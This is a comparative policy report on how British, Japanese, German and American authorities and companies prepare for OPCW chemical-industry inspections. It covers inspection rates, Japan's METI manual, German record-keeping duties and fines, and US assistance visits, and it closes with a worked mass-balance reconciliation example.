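In 2006, inspectors visited five British Schedule 2 sites, and one site could not show conclusively what had happened to the chemicals it had made. The UK government's *Annual Report on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act 1996* (2007) attributes this to insufficient records and adds that nobody suspected diversion. The government responded by reminding companies of their duties. It did not disclose whether officials had visited the site before the inspection, so it is unclear from this case whether a preliminary visit would have prevented the problem. An official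 who asked to see the records on such a visit might have noticed the gap, but only if it already existed by then.

### How much practice escorts and plants get

Britain received ten inspections in 2024, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2024 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025). Six were at OCPFs, three were at Schedule 2 sites and one was at the Porton Down facility that stores and destroys old chemical weapons. In 2025 there were five inspections. Three were at OCPFs and two were at Porton Down, one at the old-weapons facility and one at a laboratory for Schedule 1 chemicals. Inspections of industrial plants therefore fell from nine to three.

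The guide still gives the yearly average as ten. The department's own figures give an average of just under eight a year since 1997, and 5.6 a year from 2021 to 2025.

At the 2015 to 2025 inspection rate, an organisation that declares an OCPF can expect inspectors about once every 18 years. For Schedule 2 the interval is about 11 years. The guide's estimate of three to four years would fit only if about one in three of the declaring organisations had a site active enough to qualify for inspection. Many OCPF managers will probably host inspectors at most once in their careers, and the colleague who handled the last visit may have retired. A contingency plan can preserve some of what that colleague learned if someone records it there.

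The escorts see more inspections, but not many. The government does not publish how many escorts it has. If the same three people had attended all 28 inspections from 2021 to 2025, each would have a good deal of experience, and one retirement would remove a third of the team's total. If six people had taken turns, each would have attended 14, or fewer than three a year. Britain has had no Schedule 3 inspection since 2012, so an escort who started after that has never attended one at home. This would matter only if a company started production again, because Britain has no Schedule 3 producers left to inspect.

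The laboratory at Porton Down has an advantage here because it hosts inspections as well as supplying the technical adviser. But inspectors visit it almost every year, so its situation is very different from that of a factory that has never been inspected.

Training could make up for some of the missing practice, but the British government appears to have published nothing about how it trains its escorts. The guide and the recent annual reports do not describe a course or a period of shadowing experienced colleagues. *The UK Chemical Weapons Convention National Authority*, a short account of the office's work by the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, mentions helping other states build their capacity, but not how British officials learn the job. Britain has also held practice challenge inspections, including one at a defence site in June 1999 (Hansard, 1999). These must have taught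 some officials a good deal, but there is no public record of whether the escorts for commercial plants took part.

The government reports that in 2024 and 2025 the OPCW acknowledged first-class cooperation at every British site, and that no inspection left unresolved issues. It credits the authority's experience and the plants' preparation for the generally smooth record. If experience matters that much, new escorts need a way to gain it, but someone who joined in January 2022 could have attended only one inspection by the end of that year.

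## Japan: a manual of expected questions and a visit before the inspectors arrive

Japanese officials try to visit every plant after notice of an inspection and before the inspectors arrive. In Britain, an OCPF gets such a visit only on request. The Japanese officials come from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which applies the CWC to the chemical industry, and the National Institute of Technology and Evaluation (NITE), a state technical agency. Staff from both also form the escort team. NITE's *On-Site Inspection* describes the institute as the main member of the Japanese side.

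The written advice for OCPFs is in METI's *ＯＰＣＷ国際検査対応マニュアル* (2023), a Japanese manual on handling OPCW inspections, which the ministry revised that November. Officials sent out the previous edition, METI's *ＯＰＣＷ国際検査対応マニュアル* (2019), only after notice of an inspection had arrived, so it opened with a statement telling the plant about the notice. The 2023 edition is for any plant that might receive inspectors. METI asks companies to keep it within easy reach and to brief the successor properly when the person in charge changes.

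### The days after the notice

METI usually receives notice of an OCPF inspection on the Monday of the week before, and the inspection takes about two days. METI's *化学兵器禁止法の施行状況と動向* (2025), a set of slides on how the national law is working, puts the time between notice and inspection at about ten days, including one day for a visit by officials. METI's *化学兵器禁止法の施行状況と動向* (2026) reports that officials were also meeting the plant online. They check the plant's progress on its briefing documents and what facilities it can offer the inspectors, answer questions, and help with whatever is unfinished.

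If the OPCW gave only the treaty's minimum of five days' notice for an inspection starting on a Monday, the notice would come on the Wednesday before. Officials would then have Thursday and Friday to visit the plant and help it correct its documents. METI promises a visit only "as far as possible", but visits seem to be normal. In the fiscal year that ended in March 2025, NITE counted 20 attendances at plants, of which ten were preliminary visits. That leaves ten inspections, or one preliminary visit for each inspection.

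Schedule 2 sites get help earlier. METI's *化学兵器禁止法 第一種指定物質製造等事業所 実態調査の手引* (2022), a guide for these sites, describes a readiness survey that officials carry out before any notice of inspection arrives. Notice usually comes on the Wednesday before an inspection that starts on Monday, and METI expects that a site that waited until then to start compiling its documents would run out of time. The officials look at the draft briefing, the tour route, the condition of each facility and how the site makes and stores its records. The site does not need to have everything finished by the time of the survey.

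A Schedule 2 site has more to compile. METI asks for a monthly mass balance covering the past three calendar years and the current year to date, and tells the site to expect inspectors to compare the stock in its tanks with its books during the inspection. The site also reviews its last inspection report and recent declarations and lists everything that has changed since, such as a new laboratory, a renamed plant or a larger reactor. If a survey reveals a gap in the records, the site may have months or years to improve its record-keeping before inspectors come.

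### A briefing with the blanks marked

The manual contains a complete English template for the opening briefing, written for an imaginary company called METI Chemical. A second copy has notes in Japanese explaining what goes in each space. The plant fills in its location, the nearest hospitals, an organisation chart, a site map, safety rules and a table of the previous year's production. Five appendices list the staff who will attend, describe each plant and supporting facility, break production down by month, and name every chemical on the site.

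Many of the notes deal with small errors that could cause trouble later:

- The production table covers January to December. Japanese companies commonly keep their accounts from April to March, so a plant that copied its annual report would give the wrong total.
- Names, addresses and coordinates should match the latest declaration. Inspectors take their own GPS reading and ask about any difference, so the plant should know where on the site somebody took the original one.
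- The names of plants on the map should match those in the production table.
- The map should show every gate, including those the plant normally keeps shut, and mark any land or building that belongs to another company. The plant should have a lease or an extract from the property register to prove it.

The plant draws the tour route on the same map. METI wants the route to pass all the declared plants, the waste-water works and the incinerator. Planning it in advance saves walking and lets staff notice what visitors will see along the way.

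Inspectors read and sign the safety rules when they enter the country. The standard rules forbid them to touch equipment or use mobile phones in the plant area, and bar them from areas where equipment is running. That last restriction would close much of a working plant to them, but the rules also allow the two sides to negotiate access to any closed area the inspectors need to see.

A checklist of 17 questions covers the rest. Some are about lunch for ten people and whether the site or the nearest convenience store has a copier. Others require the plant to decide who will answer the inspectors, name anything it does not want them to see, and ask the staff who handled any earlier inspection what happened. METI also asks whether the escorts may use their radio microphones, which are not explosion-proof, and supplies the technical specifications so that the plant's safety staff can decide.

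### What inspectors will ask, and why

The British checklists set out the facts a plant should have ready. The Japanese manual goes further by listing the questions inspectors are likely to ask in each part of the site. METI explains that the questions are generally meant to confirm that the plant has no Schedule 1 chemicals and no equipment suited to handling them. It rarely explains individual questions, but most of the reasons can be inferred from what the equipment does.

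| Inspectors may ask about | Possibility they want to rule out |
|---|---|
| Magnetic-drive and canned pumps, which have no shaft seal that could leak | The plant pumps an extremely toxic liquid |
| Double or triple piping | The outer pipe is there to contain leaks of such a liquid |
| Tightly closed production buildings, or buildings with air pressure below that outside | The building keeps toxic vapour from escaping |
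| Control rooms with air pressure above that outside | Operators need protection from toxic gas in the plant |
| The type of gas detector and the reason for it | Staff are watching for a chemical that the plant has not declared |
| Activated carbon on laboratory fume hoods | The laboratory works with vapours too toxic to release |
| Special protective suits and gas masks | Workers handle something more dangerous than the declared products |
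| Antidotes such as atropine and PAM | The site expects nerve-agent poisoning |
| Emergency showers that do not use ordinary tap water | The showers are for decontamination after contact with a weapons agent |
| Decontamination equipment in repair workshops | Pumps and vessels come in with highly toxic residues |

Each of these features can have an innocent explanation. Pumps without seals are useful for flammable solvents, and a pesticide maker may stock atropine because some pesticides poison people in much the same way as nerve agents. Inspectors therefore want to know why the plant has these things. METI recommends short answers, such as that the law requires it, that it makes the process more efficient, or that an earlier business used it and nobody uses it now. The people who chose a pump may have retired long ago, so staff may have to search old files to find out which answer is true.

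Showing inspectors something sometimes works better than explaining it. METI says that inspectors generally accept that a site has no special antidotes once they have looked into the medicine cabinet and the first-aid boxes. In research laboratories, it is enough to outline the work as, for example, "process improvement" or "development of new products", so researchers do not have to describe the product they are developing.

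Staff may also misunderstand a question if they don't know its purpose. An engineer asked about waste water will probably talk about pollution limits. In the 2019 edition, METI explained that inspectors want to know whether the plant could secretly make material for chemical weapons, not whether the discharge harms the environment.

Supplying answers along with the questions is risky because staff may repeat an answer that is untrue at their own plant. METI seems to have become more careful about this. In 2019 it told plants to explain that laws on air pollution and fire safety required their warehouses to be designed as they were. The 2023 edition tells them to say so only where such a law applies. In 2019 METI also described the goal as convincing the inspectors that all was in order and getting them to write a report saying so. It now describes the goal as having the inspectors verify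 that all is in order. A dishonest plant could still learn from the manual what to hide, but it would have to remove the pumps and pipes as well as prepare its answers.

### A steel reactor and figures that disagreed

METI warns that an inspection could lead to an unfavourable report if records are too poor to check, if the plant manages its chemicals carelessly, or if staff refuse to answer questions without good reason or cannot answer basic ones. Small differences from the declaration matter much less, because the plant can correct them. The ministry says no Japanese inspection has led to such a report, but the manual describes two kinds of trouble.

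In one case, inspectors asked about an ordinary stainless-steel reactor, and plant staff replied that they could not answer because it was a trade secret. The inspectors' attitude changed at once. They examined every corner of places where a quick look would have been enough and asked detailed questions, and the inspection took several times as long as usual.

The refusal probably protected very little. Stainless steel is a common material for reactors, and the briefing template has a column for this information, with "SS" as the suggested abbreviation. A plant that fills in the template has to decide what it considers secret before the inspection, while officials can still explain that inspectors routinely ask what a reactor is made of. The employee may have been cautious and not realised that a refusal can look like concealment.

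The other problem is with production figures. Inspectors begin by asking how the plant calculates its output. If it makes many products, they pick two or three, including at least one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine if the plant makes one. They then usually choose two or three months at random and trace the totals back through monthly and daily reports. At some plants, inspectors began to doubt the figures because staff had recorded a product's weight without converting it to the weight of the pure chemical, or because different employees had used different methods.

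A plant that makes 240 tonnes of an 80 per cent solution has made 192 tonnes of the pure chemical. If one employee honestly enters 240 and another honestly enters 192, the plant appears to be above the 200-tonne threshold for inspection in one file and below it in the other. METI's remedy is to record every quantity as the weight of the pure chemical and to use one written method. Companies with accounting software such as SAP have an easier time, because inspectors can check the figures on screen or on a printout. Inspectors also accept a company's own system if staff can explain how it works.

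Both accounts also appeared in the 2019 edition, without dates or places. The anonymity fits a wider policy of secrecy. When the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the law implementing the CWC, it also called for measures to protect companies from harmful rumours. METI therefore publishes neither the inspection reports nor the names of the sites, although a company may disclose its own inspection. The secrecy makes it harder for plants to learn from one another, so they depend more on the ministry to pass on what went wrong elsewhere.

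### Speaking through an interpreter

The inspectors work in English, and two interpreters accompany them. The plant writes its briefing documents in English, but METI asks staff to present them and answer all questions in Japanese, even if they speak English. Everyone from the plant and the escort team can then follow what a colleague is telling the inspectors and correct it if necessary.

The Belgian trial team had recommended having an inspector who speaks the plant's language, but interpreters make this unnecessary. METI warns that nuances still get lost and misunderstandings arise, though the interpreters know the chemical industry well. It advises staff to stay calm, answer briefly and ask again whenever the interpreter's words are unclear.

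In 2023 the ministry added that anyone who does not know an answer should tell the interpreter that they will reply after checking the facts, rather than give a vague answer. Inspectors do not mind waiting for a detailed figure. A guess can do more harm than a delay, because inspectors may write it down and later find a record that contradicts it. The same advice would have helped at the plant with the steel reactor, where the employee could have asked a manager whether the information was really secret.

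Inspectors always ask for the English names of the documents that persuaded them the declaration was correct, such as a monthly production report or a batch record. METI suggests that companies choose these names in advance. Otherwise somebody has to translate them on the spot, and the company may later struggle to tell which document the inspection report refers to.

The interpreters also hear whatever the inspectors hear about the plant's processes. METI and NITE staff have a legal duty of confidentiality as public servants, but the interpreters work for a private firm hired by the inspection team. The manual therefore includes a pledge that a plant can ask the interpreters to sign individually, with the escort team acting as go-between. They promise not to disclose what they learn, during the work or afterwards. The pledge does not cover information they already had or lawfully obtained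 from another source.

### Practice for escorts, and one rehearsal in a laboratory

METI tells plant staff to imagine each stage of the inspection, predict the questions and prepare their answers, and its checklist includes whether they can answer accurately. Neither the 2023 manual nor the Schedule 2 guide calls for a mock inspection. An official who goes through the checklist with staff may well ask a few practice questions, but no one is required to act as an inspector. METI's *To support national implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, an English-language page for officials and companies in developing countries, offers material on Japan's declarations and inspections but mentions neither mock inspections nor escort training.

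Japanese escorts get regular practice at real inspections. METI counted more than 350 inspections by November 2023 and about 380 by the end of 2025, an average of 13 to 14 a year since the treaty came into force. METI's *化学兵器禁止法の施行状況と動向* (2024) lists 16 in 2023. There were eight in 2024 and 17 in 2025. By comparison, British escorts attended five inspections in 2025.

Since 2023 Japan has also accepted tours in which the same team inspects three sites in a row. A tour can take two and a half weeks. Four tours in 2025 accounted for 12 of the year's 17 inspections. An escort who stays for a whole tour gains experience quickly, but METI and NITE have to get three plants ready for it. The two bodies have begun sharing files online so their staff can work on the same documents at once.

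Officials also take their experience with them when they change posts. METI is now writing a shorter "quick guide" so that a newly posted official can handle the essential tasks in the limited time after a notice, which suggests that the existing instructions are too long for someone who needs them within days of starting the job. METI also gives talks to companies, and in the winter of 2025 to 2026 it spoke about inspections to members of the Japan Chemical Industry Association. That same winter, NITE ran a course that included an overview of the law.

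The clearest example of a Japanese rehearsal is in chemical analysis. When inspectors bring instruments and test samples from a plant, Japan normally runs a "counter-analysis", testing the same samples on similar equipment to check the inspectors' results. The plant has to provide two rooms of about 20 square metres, each with air conditioning and three electrical circuits, and the instruments run day and night. The Japanese team starts its own instruments on the Friday before the inspection. Japan brings its own analysts, so unlike the French trial, it does not depend on the plant's laboratory.

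These inspections have become rare. In 2022 METI still told plants that Japan received about one a year, but the one in 2025 was the first in six years. During the gap, NITE worried that its staff would lose their skill at the analysis, so it ran a mock one in-house in fiscal 2024. The lease on its instruments was also about to end, so NITE compared them with those at its product safety centre, found the centre's instruments good enough and arranged to share them. NITE carried out the counter-analysis for the real inspection later in 2025.

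The exercise let NITE's chemists practise a task some of them might never have performed at a real inspection. It took place inside the institute, so it could not show whether a plant's wiring would carry the load or how staff would react if the two laboratories disagreed.

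## Germany: preparation written into law

Germany has made legal duties of several preparations that British and Japanese officials mainly advise plants to make, and it can fine companies that neglect them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security also offers its handbook to companies as assistance. The German duties are in the 1994 law that implements the CWC, and an amending act added most of the detail on records. The federal law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, published that act on 4 March 2024 as *Gesetz zur Änderung des Ausführungsgesetzes zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen sowie außenwirtschaftlicher Vorschriften* (2024), and it took effect the next day. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, had passed the government's October 2023 bill unchanged, according to the Bundesrat's paper of the same title (2024).

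### Who escorts the inspectors

The Foreign Office is Germany's national authority, but the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) handles industry. Companies send BAFA their declarations twice a year. BAFA checks them, forwards them to The Hague and supplies the escort team for routine plant inspections. A military office, the Bundeswehr Verification Centre, escorts most other inspections, including those involving old chemical weapons, which still occasionally turn up in Germany.

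Escort duty used to depend on who owned the site. Under the 1994 text, in the Bundestag's *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Auswärtigen Ausschusses* (1994), the military centre escorted inspectors in the defence ministry's area and BAFA's predecessor did so everywhere else. In the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Ausführungsgesetzes zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen sowie außenwirtschaftlicher Vorschriften* (2023), which contains the bill and its reasoning, the government explained that it changed this because it wanted the agency with the most expertise to supply the escorts. It also abolished the option of holding an inspection without escorts, because experience had shown that they were always necessary.

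According to BAFA's page on OPCW inspections, its escorts' main aims are to make sure that inspectors can use their rights under the treaty and that companies can protect theirs, especially their confidential know-how. A company that wants to keep inspectors out of a room may use documents or other means to show that nothing in it serves a forbidden purpose. If this does not satisfy the head of the escort team, the company has to let the inspectors in, even if it appeals. The head of the team therefore needs to know enough chemistry to tell whether the documents answer the inspectors' question. The escorts must also respect the company's legitimate interests as far as circumstances allow.

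German law gives companies some protection if a secret gets out. The state is liable for damage that inspectors cause in the course of their work, and since 2024 this liability has expressly included breaches of the confidentiality rules by OPCW staff. According to the government, no damage from such a breach has come to light since the treaty took effect.

A challenge inspection could involve both offices. After receiving the request, the Foreign Office would decide whether the inspection was mainly military or mainly civilian, and this would determine who supplied the escorts. If the site had both military and industrial parts, each office would handle its own part. The escorts could film vehicles leaving the site and require the company to help monitor the exits. With 12 hours' notice, the two offices would have little time to agree on who does what. Germany took part in practice challenge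 inspections during the treaty negotiations, long before the present division of work.

### A manager with the power to decide

A company must name an inspection officer if BAFA or the head of the escort team asks for one. The officer must be able to give any internal instruction the inspection requires and make decisions on the company's behalf, and must see that the company meets its legal duties. The rule has been in the law since 1994.

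A German inspection officer therefore needs more authority than a liaison officer does under the British guide. At the Japanese plant where staff refused to discuss an ordinary steel reactor, an officer with that authority could have released the information on the spot. But a company does not have to name an officer until an official asks. If a company with a Schedule 2 site waits for notice of an inspection, it may have only two days to prepare the officer. The 2024 Act does not require a deputy or any training.

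The Act also places the inspection duties on both the owner of the premises and the company that operates the plant. In 1994 they applied only to the owner. The government was concerned that a contract between the two, or ignorance of the treaty, could hinder an inspection.

### Three hours to produce the records

Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites face the strictest deadline. Within three hours of the inspection team's arrival, they must hand over their records of everything they have to declare, together with their yearly balances, for the last three completed calendar years and the current year. The government set the deadline at the start of the inspection so that inspectors would have time to finish checking the figures. The opening briefing can also last three hours, so the papers should be ready by the time it ends.

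The Act also regulates record-keeping throughout the year, because a company cannot create three years of reliable records in three hours. Any company with a duty to declare must record the relevant data as soon as they arise. Schedule 1 and 2 sites must also record every movement within the facility of the declared chemicals and of the chemicals immediately before and after them in the process. They must note their year-end stocks of the declared chemicals, draw up a balance and keep the documents for five years.

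Recording the neighbouring chemicals gives inspectors a second way to check the figures. Suppose a plant declares 50 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical, but the raw material it used would normally yield 60. Even if the plant's production and sales figures for the chemical agreed, inspectors would notice that 10 tonnes could be missing. The explanation may be harmless, such as a poor yield, but the plant would need records to support it.

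The Act requires a balance only for each completed year, but the three-hour rule requires records and balances that include the current year. A site inspected in September, for example, would be safest keeping a running balance that it can update after the notice arrives.

Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs have lighter duties. They must record what they declare in a way that lets inspectors check it, and show business documents when the head of the escort team asks. The three-hour deadline, the yearly balance and the five-year rule do not apply to them.

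### What a company can and cannot pay for

The Act sets fines of up to €20,000 for breaches of the more specific duties, including careless ones. BAFA imposes the fines in its area of responsibility.

| Duty | Sites | Fine for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Name an inspection officer on request | All | Yes |
| Brief the inspectors on the site, its activities and its safety rules | All | No |
| Tell staff, on request, to answer truthfully and completely | All | Yes |
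| Record the declared data | All declared sites | Yes |
| Keep records for five years | Schedules 1 and 2 | Yes |
| Hand over records and balances within three hours | Schedules 1 and 2 | Yes |
| Measure the stocks on request | Schedules 1 and 2 | Yes |
| Provide workrooms and transport on site | All declared sites | No |

The government attached no fine to duties that it considered too vague to enforce with one. BAFA can therefore fine a company for a missing balance, but not for a briefing that leaves the inspectors confused. The fine for staff answers is also limited, because the company's duty is to instruct its staff to answer. Employees may refuse to answer if the truth would expose them or a close relative to prosecution, and they must be told of this right. It does not cover trade secrets.

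Penalties used to be harsher. The 1994 text allowed fines of up to 50,000 marks, about €25,600, for breaches of the inspection duties, and up to five years in prison if a breach could seriously endanger Germany's foreign relations. The 2024 Act abolished this prison sentence, though building or trading in chemical weapons remains a crime. The government considered the sentence disproportionate for administrative offences. It did not expect any company to bar inspectors without good reason, and noted that the police could overcome such resistance.

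A fine of €20,000 is small for a large chemical company. The Act probably has more effect by listing exactly what managers must keep, because a company lawyer can turn that list into internal instructions.

### Audits before and after an inspection

BAFA can ask companies for information and business documents, and companies must let its staff in during normal working hours to carry out an audit. BAFA's predecessor already had this power in 1994, but only to check compliance with German law. The 2024 Act added a second purpose, helping to carry out OPCW inspections. The government intends BAFA to use the power for this second purpose only in justified individual cases, for example where it matters that a site can show it has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals.

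BAFA can also ask any Schedule 1 or 2 site for the previous year's balance without visiting. If the figures do not add up, it can order the company to explain them or produce the underlying records. Requesting a yearly balance might have revealed the gap in the British Schedule 2 site's records months before inspectors found it in 2006. The Act does not say how often BAFA should request balances or carry out audits.

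An audit partly resembles a Japanese readiness survey, but the auditor comes from the office that can impose a fine. A manager who discovers a gap in the records therefore has a reason to fix it without reporting it. Companies would be more likely to report problems if they trusted BAFA to treat honest reports leniently. The Act does not guarantee leniency, although people can refuse to give BAFA answers that would expose them to a penalty.

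The company's duties continue after the inspectors leave. If the inspectors could not achieve the aims of the inspection, the company must clear up the uncertainties in the final report and correct the faults when the responsible German office asks. That office can visit to check the corrections. The company must also accept a further visit by the OPCW to clarify any remaining questions. The government added these rules to protect Germany from diplomatic damage. They also give the company a second chance to find a missing delivery note, although the final report will already have recorded the doubt.

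### Does the record-keeping pay for itself?

The government acknowledged that recording and preparing data would create extra work for companies, but argued that less effort during inspections would offset it. The bill does not estimate how many companies the new duties affect, how long a balance takes to prepare or how much time it saves. The Bundestag foreign affairs committee's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Auswärtigen Ausschusses* (2023) recommends the bill but adds no evidence on this point.

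The claim could still be true, but it depends heavily on how often inspectors come, and a site they never visit would save no time. Suppose a site spends two extra working days a year on its records and receives inspectors every four years, which comes to eight extra days per inspection. If five employees would otherwise spend four days each with the inspectors, the records would have to save eight of those 20 days, or 40 per cent, to make up for the extra work.

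After discussing possible burdens with the VCI, the German chemical industry association, the government said the new duties matched what OPCW inspectors expect anyway, which makes low costs plausible. Companies that already kept good records have little extra work, but their inspections may not get much shorter because they could already produce the papers. The biggest change should come at companies with poor records, which face the most new work and the greatest risk of an uncertainty.

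Preventing an uncertainty is a better reason for the rules than saving companies time. The German state has to answer for an unresolved uncertainty, while a company deciding how much to spend on its files would mostly consider its own costs. A legal duty therefore makes sense even if it costs companies more than it saves them.

BAFA attends every routine inspection of German industry, so it could test the government's argument by comparing how long the records check took, and how often inspectors left with questions about the figures, before and after March 2024. The bill does not provide for such an evaluation. The government ruled out an expiry date for the rules, saying that they corrected known shortcomings.

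### No duty to rehearse

Neither the bill nor the Act mentions mock inspections, and there seems to be no public account of a German plant rehearsing a routine inspection. Companies must help the escorting office prepare for an inspection, but only as far as the office's legal tasks require. The government's main example of this help was monitoring the exits in a challenge inspection. BAFA probably could not use this duty to make a plant rehearse an entire routine inspection.

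BAFA and the VCI may help companies in ways that the law does not describe. For instance, BAFA's general leaflet on export control has a chapter on the Convention. But the 2024 Act does not require BAFA to hold courses for companies or set any training for its escorts, even though the head of an escort team can overrule a company on access to its plant.

A company could rehearse the three-hour rule without government help. A manager from another department could ask for the records without warning, choose a month at random and see whether the staff can trace that month's total back to the daily reports in time. The manager could also do this on a day when the inspection officer is away.

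## United States: advance teams, site assistance visits and a records rehearsal

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security offers American companies two kinds of free, voluntary help with inspections. Long before any inspection, a company can request a site assistance visit, in which officials check its records and opening briefing. Once notice of an inspection arrives, the company can request an advance team, which the bureau sends to the area ahead of the inspectors.

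### What the two teams do

An older edition of the Bureau of Industry and Security's handbook lists what officials cover on either visit. They listen to the site's briefing, check that the declaration is current and compare the boundary of the declared area with the site diagram. They verify the coordinates, review the tour route and go through the records behind the declaration. They also discuss how the company will protect confidential information and what questions the inspectors may ask. Smaller topics include badges, protective equipment, press enquiries and lunch.

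Only the advance team reviews the inspection mandate, agrees on working hours, discusses the proposed inspection plan and trains the employees who will accompany the inspectors around the plant. The mandate doesn't exist until the notice arrives, but a plant could train those employees much earlier. Neither list includes a mock inspection.

The advance team usually reaches the area one or two days after the OPCW's notice, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 716*, the American regulation on routine inspections. If the OPCW gives only the minimum notice, the team has three or four days to prepare at an OCPF but at most one day at a Schedule 2 site. Schedule 2 sites therefore have more to gain from an earlier visit.

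In its current handbook, the Bureau of Industry and Security says that the escort team itself helps the plant after notice of an inspection, arriving early if the plant asks. The same officials can then correct the plant's briefing and later negotiate access with the inspectors. By then they will know which building worries the manager and why.

### Four hours to consent

The American government has to ask for the company's consent before an inspection, whereas in Britain nobody can go to court to stop or delay one. The State Department sends the owner and the operator a written notice, normally within six hours of hearing from the OPCW. The Bureau of Industry and Security separately contacts the person named in the site's declaration and asks whether the company consents and whether it wants help preparing.

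If the company does not consent within four hours, the bureau seeks an administrative warrant, a court order that allows a regulatory inspection without evidence of a crime. If the notice takes the full six hours and the company takes its full four, 38 of a Schedule 2 site's 48 hours remain.

Whoever gives consent also attests that they have the authority to give it, so a company needs to decide in advance who that person is and who will stand in when they are unavailable. This is one of the easiest things to rehearse. Someone can call the plant's contact on a Sunday and time how long it takes to reach a person who can consent.

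Consent covers any area, object, interview or record that the inspectors need for their task. A manager who has consented cannot refuse access to individual rooms, because the head of the escort team decides whether each request is reasonable. The main exception is technology under American arms export controls, including technical data on Schedule 1 chemicals and some Schedule 2 chemicals. Nobody may disclose this technology to the inspectors without government authorisation, and a company that knows it has any must identify it to the escorts.

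### Secrets and the boundary of the site

Escorts protect only the secrets that a company has identified, so the older handbook suggests naming one person to decide on confidentiality and access. It also suggests describing the process with a simple block diagram that omits flow rates, operating conditions and yields. The Bureau of Industry and Security's May 2004 guidance, *Lessons Learned from Industry Inspections*, recommends that everyone involved attend the opening briefing so that staff know which areas are sensitive and are less likely to contradict one another.

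Covering a machine shows visitors that it is interesting, so the bureau also suggests "hide in place", which means leaving equipment uncovered and planning the route and presentation so that nothing draws attention to it. This avoids the suspicion that British officials associate with routine covering. But it works only if the plant has an answer ready and the guide knows what to do when an inspector asks about the machine anyway.

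Chemical samples can also reveal secrets. By 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security had arranged for chemists from the Defense and Energy Departments to support its escorts if inspectors asked for a sample. It had told companies about "blinding" software, which limits what the analysis can show.

A company can reduce its exposure before any inspection by drawing its site boundary correctly. A declared site consists of the plants one operator controls, plus shared facilities such as laboratories, warehouses and the medical centre. If several businesses operate behind one fence, the declared site can be smaller than the fenced area. The older handbook advised companies to keep the declared area as small as possible to restrict inspectors' access.

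The current advice emphasizes proof more. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Lessons learned from industry inspections* says that the entire declared site is open to verification and that the company must justify the site's boundary with official documents. The company should also give the site a different name from the surrounding complex, so that inspectors do not arrive expecting to see the whole complex.

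American officials and inspectors disagreed several times about access in the first 18 months of industry inspections, which began in May 2000. The Bureau of Industry and Security reports that fuller orientation tours and clearer guidance on boundaries resolved these disagreements. A tour of the whole site seems a small concession for a host, since inspectors in a van mostly see the outside of buildings.

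### Guards, alarms and blast walls

The Bureau of Industry and Security noted in 2004 that the treaty does not set out a method for verifying that a site has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. The bureau therefore made its own list of features that might indicate weapons work. Plant staff point out which features their site lacks and explain the ones it has. Many of these features are required or routine in the United States but may be unusual in an inspector's home country.

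The bureau does not explain each entry, but the likely reasoning is not hard to reconstruct.

| Feature | What it could suggest | A possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Armed guards, dogs or motion detectors | The site holds weapons material | The company fears theft or sabotage |
| A site far from homes or near a government installation | The work is secret or exceptionally dangerous | Land was cheap, or planning rules keep chemical plants away from houses |
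| Enclosed control rooms | Operators need protection from a weapons agent | The walls keep out noise, heat and smoke |
| Blast protection | Workers fill munitions with explosives and chemicals | The process uses flammable gas |
| Systems that drench equipment with water | The plant expects a release of toxic agent | Water cools the tanks in a fire |
| Alarms, evacuation signs and emergency shelters | A leak could kill people across the site | Safety rules require them, or the region has tornadoes |

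Staff learn to explain these features partly during the assistance visit, when officials walk the route with them and discuss likely questions. A plant could keep practicing by having someone from another site walk the same route and ask about everything. An outsider is useful because people who pass a shelter every morning stop noticing it, and may never have known why the company built it.

Guards are harder to explain than shelters because security arrangements are sensitive. The bureau promises to keep site security information from the inspectors if the company has identified it. A guide should therefore be able to say that the guards are there to prevent theft without saying how many work at night.

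The list is useful for organising a tour but gives only weak evidence of compliance. A producer who cared little about workers' safety could do without shelters, alarms and antidotes, while a harmless plant may have all of them. Combinations of features are more informative, as are the materials the reactors are made of and the records of what went through them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also suggests searching the site's database for the registry numbers that identify Schedule 1 chemicals. The Belgian trial showed that such a search can mislead, since the plant's stock computer returned "not present" even for a nonsense code. Staff could first search by registry number for a chemical known to be on the site. If the system finds it, a blank result for a nerve agent is more convincing.

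### A records rehearsal with 0.8 tonnes missing

The bureau advises staff at Schedule 2 sites to answer inspectors' requests for the mass balance by first explaining how a figure gets from an operator's log into the company's database. Staff then arrange the records so that an inspector can go from the yearly total to the monthly summaries, then to the sheets for individual batches and deliveries. Inspectors usually pick some batches to check.

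Staff should not copy the current guidance's formula for a chemical that a plant consumes. As printed, it reads:

opening stock + amount consumed = amount consumed + closing stock

The amount consumed appears on both sides and cancels out, so the formula holds only if the stock is the same at the end of the year as at the start. The 2004 guidance has the more sensible "opening inventory + receipts" on the left, but it still omits material that the plant ships out again.

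The correct formula follows from the usual mass balance: whatever was on site or arrived must have been used, left or still be there. For a plant that consumes a chemical without making any, this gives:

opening stock + receipts = consumption + shipments + closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 40 tonnes of a chemical, receives 120, consumes 130 and ships 5. It had 160 tonnes in total and used or shipped 135, so 25 should remain. Someone measures the tanks, counts the drums and finds 24.2 tonnes, so the staff have to explain the missing 0.8.

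Using the formula from 2004, they would have expected 30 tonnes and spent the morning looking for 5.8 missing tonnes, five of which they had shipped.

The missing 0.8 tonnes is half a per cent of the 160 tonnes the plant handled. Weighing errors could account for it, since the scales in the Akzo trial were accurate to about 1 per cent. But a manager can't know that the scales are the cause without checking. If the plant counts its stock every quarter, the staff can find out when the shortfall appeared.

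| Quarter | Received | Consumed | Shipped | Stock expected | Stock counted | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 32 | 1 | 37 | 36.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 30 | 33 | 1 | 33 | 32.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 30 | 34 | 2 | 27 | 26.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 30 | 31 | 1 | 25 | 24.2 | 0.8 |

The gap grows by 0.5 tonnes in the third quarter and by 0.1 in each of the other three. Random weighing errors would probably have produced a surplus at some point, so the repeated losses need another explanation. The bureau's list of common causes includes waste, reblending, calculation errors and material left behind in drums or tank wagons.

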